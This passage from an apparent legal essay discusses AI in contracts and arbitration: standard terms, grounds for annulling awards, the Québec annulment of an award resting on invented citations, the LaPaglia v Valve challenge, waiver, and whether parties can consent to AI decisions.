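Kevin Davis takes a more favourable view of such bodies in *The Role of Nonprofits in the Production of Boilerplate* (2006). Anyone can copy a good clause, so a law firm that spends months perfecting one may earn little from it. A trade association can support the work with members' dues and volunteers' time. Users may also trust it more because it does not have to profit from each form. If he is right, associations should produce better AI terms than individual firms would, and should keep them up to date as long as their members care about the subject.

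Both accounts can be right about the same organisation, because the volunteers who make a free form possible also have employers. Law firms and large companies can spare someone for a drafting committee for a year, but a small subcontractor usually can't, so it helps to know who is on the committee. When ISDA replaced LIBOR, its members included both buyers and sellers of derivatives, and a bank could be on either side of the next trade. Surveyors never switch sides with their clients in this way, and publishers seldom do with authors.

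### Does competition keep drafters honest?

Defenders of standard terms reply that drafters cannot favor themselves as much as they like. A vendor with unpopular terms loses customers to a rival, and nobody uses an association's form if it is too one-sided. The terms vendors offer to businesses are good evidence for this view. Companies care about their secrets and employ people to read contracts, so vendors promise not to train on company data, though no law requires it.

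The argument is much weaker for consumers, because they rarely read the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. A vendor that improved a term would therefore win almost no sales. Anthropic's change also went against the prediction. Its earlier default set it apart from rivals that trained on consumer chats, and it gave that up when competition among the labs was intense. Competition for customers may have favoured the old default, but the labs were also competing to build better models, and the chats were useful for that.

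Reputation can make up for some of this. Bebchuk and Posner (2006) argue in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* that a seller concerned about its reputation may treat customers better than its contract requires. Hotels, for example, often don't charge for a late checkout even when they could. This works when customers can see how the company behaves and tell others about it. They cannot see whether a model was trained on a particular chat, so a vendor that used more data than people expected would risk few complaints.

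Publishing opt-out rates could put reputational pressure on vendors. A vendor already knows how many users turned training off, and could report separately on those who saw a preset switch and those who had to choose yes or no with neither option selected. If 10% refused in the first group and 60% in the second, most of the acceptance in the first group would be due to the preset, and journalists and rival companies could quote those figures.

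## What courts enforce and what no agreement can waive

A company that loses an arbitration and then learns that someone broke an AI rule has one strong remedy left, which is to attack the award. It usually can't appeal just because the tribunal got the facts or the law wrong. But it can ask a court at the seat to annul the award or, if the winner tries to collect in another country, ask a court there to refuse enforcement. The United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), known as the New York Convention, limits the grounds for refusal in the more than 170 countries that have joined it. Four of the grounds in Article V could matter for AI:

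- a party could not present its case, for instance because the tribunal relied on facts from an AI tool that neither side had seen (Article V(1)(b));
- the make-up of the tribunal or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had none, from the law of the country where the arbitration took place (V(1)(d));
- a court at the seat has annulled the award (V(1)(e));
- enforcement would violate the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect (V(2)(b)).

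Under V(1)(d), a default rule gives the losing party a stronger basis for a challenge than a guideline does. Suppose the KCAB rules banned arbitrators from using AI to assess evidence, and the arbitrator in the sensor case did so anyway. The rules count as part of the companies' agreement, so the loser could argue that the procedure departed from it. If the ban appeared only in a guideline that nobody had adopted, the arbitrator would not have broken an agreed term, and the loser would have to show unfairness or a breach of the law at the seat.

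A court might not treat a guideline as the parties' agreement just because the tribunal has put it into a procedural order. The order binds the parties, but it is the tribunal's own direction, which the tribunal can usually change. Companies that care about the rule should sign it themselves and have the tribunal record their agreement in the order.

Even when the parties have agreed on a rule, a court may read it differently from the institution that applies it. Born and Salas (2024) discuss cases in which the parties had chosen an institution's rules, but courts disagreed with how the institution used them to decide the number of arbitrators. They conclude that courts are still working out how to apply Article V(1)(d).

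### How serious the breach has to be

The New York Convention doesn't specify how serious a procedural breach must be, but most courts require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the award, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Some ask whether the breach caused substantial injustice, and others ask whether the outcome would have been different without it. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2026) rejected three challenges by the Indian company Tata Power, saying that only irregularities that are "egregious and occasion real and proven prejudice" justify intervention.

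These thresholds matter most for a duty to disclose AI use. An arbitrator who secretly has a model draft a chronology, and then checks every date, has broken the duty but probably hasn't changed the result, so most courts would not annul the award. A secret AI assessment of a key witness is more likely to lead to annulment because it could have determined the outcome.

A party's breach is also harder to use as grounds for challenging an award than a breach by the tribunal. If the German supplier hides its use of AI, the tribunal may still have followed the agreed procedure as far as it knew. English law allows a challenge for fraud, which might cover a party that knowingly submitted invented authorities. But Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) notes that this requires cogent evidence of deliberate deception. The buyer would do better to catch the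 supplier during the case and ask for costs.

### Five authorities that did not exist

The first publicly reported annulment over AI came from Québec. Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about CAD 1.2 million from a public health authority in Montréal for a period when it had beds available but no residents. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the association that represents such providers didn't submit the notice until August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten names, and Michel Jeanniot took the case. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late.

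Jeanniot's award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitral award to support the deadline, but none of them existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. A real decision had a number similar to the arbitral award's, but it concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, and Jeanniot had cited the nonexistent award for a limit set by contract. His own reasoning relied only on these five authorities, and the others he cited appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

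Osman and the association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and the court did so on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. They first argued that the 90-day limit violated public policy. The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected this argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, and because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contractual duty to give notice within 120 days.

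Their second argument was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The health authority replied that Québec's list of grounds for annulment does not include the use of AI. Sheehan agreed but said this did not settle the matter. He gave four reasons against delegating the drafting of an award: people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, writing out the reasons often reveals that a first impression was wrong, arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and the public has to be able to trust arbitration. Assistants may still help with research, translation and citations, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting.

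Sheehan then applied a two-step test. The court first asks whether there was a significant breach of the agreed procedure. If there was, the court weighs the nature of the breach, whether the breach undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. A formal slip that could not have changed the outcome doesn't count.

The health authority wanted expert evidence that AI had been involved, but Sheehan required proof only on the balance of probabilities. Because every legal authority cited was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". A party could reasonably believe that proper research would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He added that an award might survive if AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. No appeal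 appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from invented citations to a delegated decision. Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, his failure was in checking the authorities, not in delegating the decision. It is also debatable whether the invented citations affected the outcome. Sheehan himself had found a real precedent that supported the same result as the award, but the judgment mentions another dispute on the same issue in which the arbitrator reached a different conclusion.

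A default duty to check citations would have fitted these facts better than the ban on delegation. Osman would have needed to show only that Jeanniot had not checked the authorities, which was obvious, and that the failure was serious. The judgment mentions no AI rule in the parties' agreement, so Sheehan had to derive the ban from general principles. That suggests an express ban on delegating the decision would add little in Québec, but rules on checking and disclosure would add more. Other courts may follow the same reasoning. Noerr, a German law firm, considers the ruling useful guidance for arbitrations seated in Germany.

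### The Steam award

An American challenge to an arbitration award failed before anyone considered its argument about AI. John LaPaglia, a user of the games platform Steam, claimed $3,266.72 from its owner, Valve, for allegedly inflated prices. The arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to annul the award, arguing in part that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI.

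The evidence was circumstantial. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* describes a 29-page award that came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and allegedly contained facts from outside the record. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*, LaPaglia also said the arbitrator used AI to write articles and wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the award. Esports Legal News (2025) reports that Valve called this conjecture and suggested that a template or hard work over the holidays could explain the speed.

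The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation* for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let federal courts hear petitions like LaPaglia's. The petition raised no issue of federal law, so more than $75,000 had to be at stake. The arbitration award was $0, the claimed damages came to $9,800.16 even when tripled, and the petition did not estimate the legal fees LaPaglia hoped to recover. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

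State courts can hear challenges to small awards, but few people will pay a lawyer to fight over $3,000. AI drafting also saves the most, relative to the sum in dispute, in small cases. Annulment is therefore a weak deterrent in the cases where arbitrators may be most tempted to use it, unless the institution checks for itself.

No court appears to have annulled another award over AI since the Québec ruling. In the closest later case, *FJL v TGO* (July 2026), a South African appeal court found 11 discrepancies in an acting judge's judgment, including a case that did not exist. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) reports that Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. All three appeal judges agreed that the children in the case should stay at their school for the time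 being. Appeal judges can decide a point again themselves, but a court that annuls an award usually can't replace the arbitrator's decision with its own.

### Losing the right to object

Like the KCAB rules, national laws can penalise a party that does not object to a breach in time. In England, a party that takes part without objecting loses its right to object later, unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that a company may be unable to challenge its opponent's invented cases later if it misses them at the time, because looking up a citation takes only minutes. This rule does not apply if the invented cases first appear in the final award, because the parties had no earlier chance to object.

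A party that stays away from an arbitration can still forfeit its objections. Gazprom, the Russian energy company, disputed an arbitration clause by letter and then took no part in a case brought by Ukraine's Naftogaz. It later argued that two of the arbitrators lacked impartiality. In January 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court held that Gazprom had forfeited this objection by not raising it during the arbitration (Practical Law Arbitration, *Swiss Supreme Court rules that non-participating respondent forfeited right*, 2026).

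Waiver gives arbitrators a self-interested reason to disclose their use of AI. Suppose the arbitrator in the sensor case writes to both companies that a named tool will summarise the witness statements. If neither objects promptly, the loser will have trouble challenging the award on that basis. If the arbitrator hides the tool, a company that later discovers it can still object. The notice has to be specific, though, because the companies can hardly tell what they could object to if it says only that the tribunal "may use technology".

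Under UNCITRAL's model law, a party that fails to object can waive requirements in the parties' agreement and provisions that the parties could have changed, but not mandatory provisions. If personal judgment by the arbitrator is mandatory, the parties cannot waive it by staying silent or by signing an agreement.

### Can parties agree to a decision by AI?

Wolters Kluwer holds that the parties' consent cannot validate a decision the arbitrator delegated to AI, because they gave the mandate to a person. This is somewhat circular, since parties who can give one mandate could presumably give another. A better argument is that the state lets courts enforce awards almost like judgments because someone independent has judged the case, and two companies cannot extend that privilege to any process they choose. They could still agree by contract to be bound by an AI system's answer, much as companies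 let an accountant fix a price. The winner would then have to sue for breach of contract and could not rely on the New York Convention.

Milo takes the opposite view, arguing that because arbitration rests on consent, the parties can agree to give AI a substantive role if the process is transparent and their consent is informed. In 1999, as a trainee, Milo wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds, and the losing company cited this when it tried to have the award overturned. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. But the court added that an assistant may "in no circumstances" take over the decision, and that the question is whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment. On that reasoning, parties can consent to an AI draft, but the arbitrator still has to decide.

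Among the major seats of arbitration, France is the hardest place to argue that parties can consent to an AI arbitrator. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, and Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator. But Article 1450 applies to domestic arbitration, and Article 1506 does not list it among the rules that extend to international cases. If the two sensor companies had chosen Paris as their seat, they could therefore argue that Article 1450 did not bind them, though a court might well annul the award anyway for breach of the arbitrator's duty to comply with the mandate.

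English law is more open. Section 26(1) of the Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal, and the parties cannot contract out of it. But that provision deals with what happens when an arbitrator dies, not how much help a living one may accept. A party that had knowingly agreed to an AI draft would also struggle to show that the draft caused it substantial injustice. In a lecture on AI, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Judiciary of England and Wales), England's second most senior judge opposed autonomous decisions by machines "without the fully informed consent of the parties". He was speaking of judges, and if consent can be enough in a public court, it is hard to see why it should never be enough in arbitration.

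The Québec judgment supports both sides. Sheehan relied mainly on the parties' choice of arbitrator, which suggests that they could choose differently. He also quoted the Supreme Court of Canada's rule that a body may not delegate its power without express or implied authorisation from the statute that created it. The parties' agreement could similarly authorise an arbitrator to delegate. But Sheehan also relied on public confidence in arbitration, which two companies cannot waive. Nobody in the case had consented to AI, so he did not have to decide whether consent would have been enough. Torkin Manes, a Canadian law firm, adds that a public body with permission to delegate must still give the delegate standards to guide its decisions. By analogy, a clause that named the AI system and set criteria for it would be safer than one that only allowed "AI".

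Consent at the seat of arbitration does not guarantee enforcement elsewhere, so an award that survives in London could still face a public-policy objection in another country. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* argues that the convention offers no clear framework for AI that generates the substance of an award. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a journal article, proposes separate tracks for AI-assisted and AI-exclusive arbitration. This distinction is sensible because, when the parties have consented, an AI draft that a person properly reworks is much easier to defend than a decision no person made.

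For an arbitral institution, this makes a default ban on AI drafting safer than a default permission. If the rules let AI draft an award's reasons, the losing party can argue that it never read the rule and so never gave informed consent. If the rules forbid AI drafting unless both parties expressly agree, any permitted use comes with a record of their consent. Courts at some seats may still reject the award, but the winning party will have the best available evidence that both sides consented.

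### How a party could find out

All these arguments depend on someone discovering the AI use. Osman's side and the parties in *FJL v TGO* had citations that anyone could look up. In the latter case, the father's lawyers audited the judgment's references and took the results to a librarian, according to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*. An arbitrator who checks the citations removes this evidence. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect AI use without such glaring errors, and quotes a lawyer who calls the Québec case "kind of an anomaly". As AI tools make fewer mistakes and arbitrators learn to check their output, such cases should become rarer even if AI use grows.

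Writing style is poor evidence that AI drafted an award. Suppose AI drafted 10 awards out of 100, and a detection program correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag nine AI-drafted awards and nine human ones, so a flag would be right only half the time, which is not enough even on the balance of probabilities. Asking a chatbot is worse, because its error rate is unknown. LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case, but the words apparently came from an annotation to the case, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) traced to the website of a legal AI company.

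Parties have discovered other kinds of borrowed work through billing records or by chance. The company that lost before Peter Reynolds learned from his detailed bill who had drafted the award. In *DJP v DJO* (2025), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award after finding that nearly half of it had been copied from earlier ones. AI was not the cause. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell explain in *Arbitration* that the copying came to light because the same respondent was involved in all three cases. The presiding arbitrator had also sat in all three, according to Arbitration Law Monthly's *Rules of natural justice*. Arbitration is largely confidential, so most parties never see another award by their arbitrator.

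A disclosure default would make it easier to ask about AI use and riskier to lie about it, though it would not reveal secret use. It would also help if evidence of secret use turned up later, perhaps in a bill or from a former assistant. The losing party could then point to a breach of the agreed procedure, but it would still have to show that the breach was serious.

The last requirement would defeat many challenges, so an institution should not leave enforcement to the courts. The ICC already cuts arbitrators' fees for late awards. An institution could also cut the fees of an arbitrator who failed to disclose AI use, without annulling the award and making both companies pay for a second arbitration.
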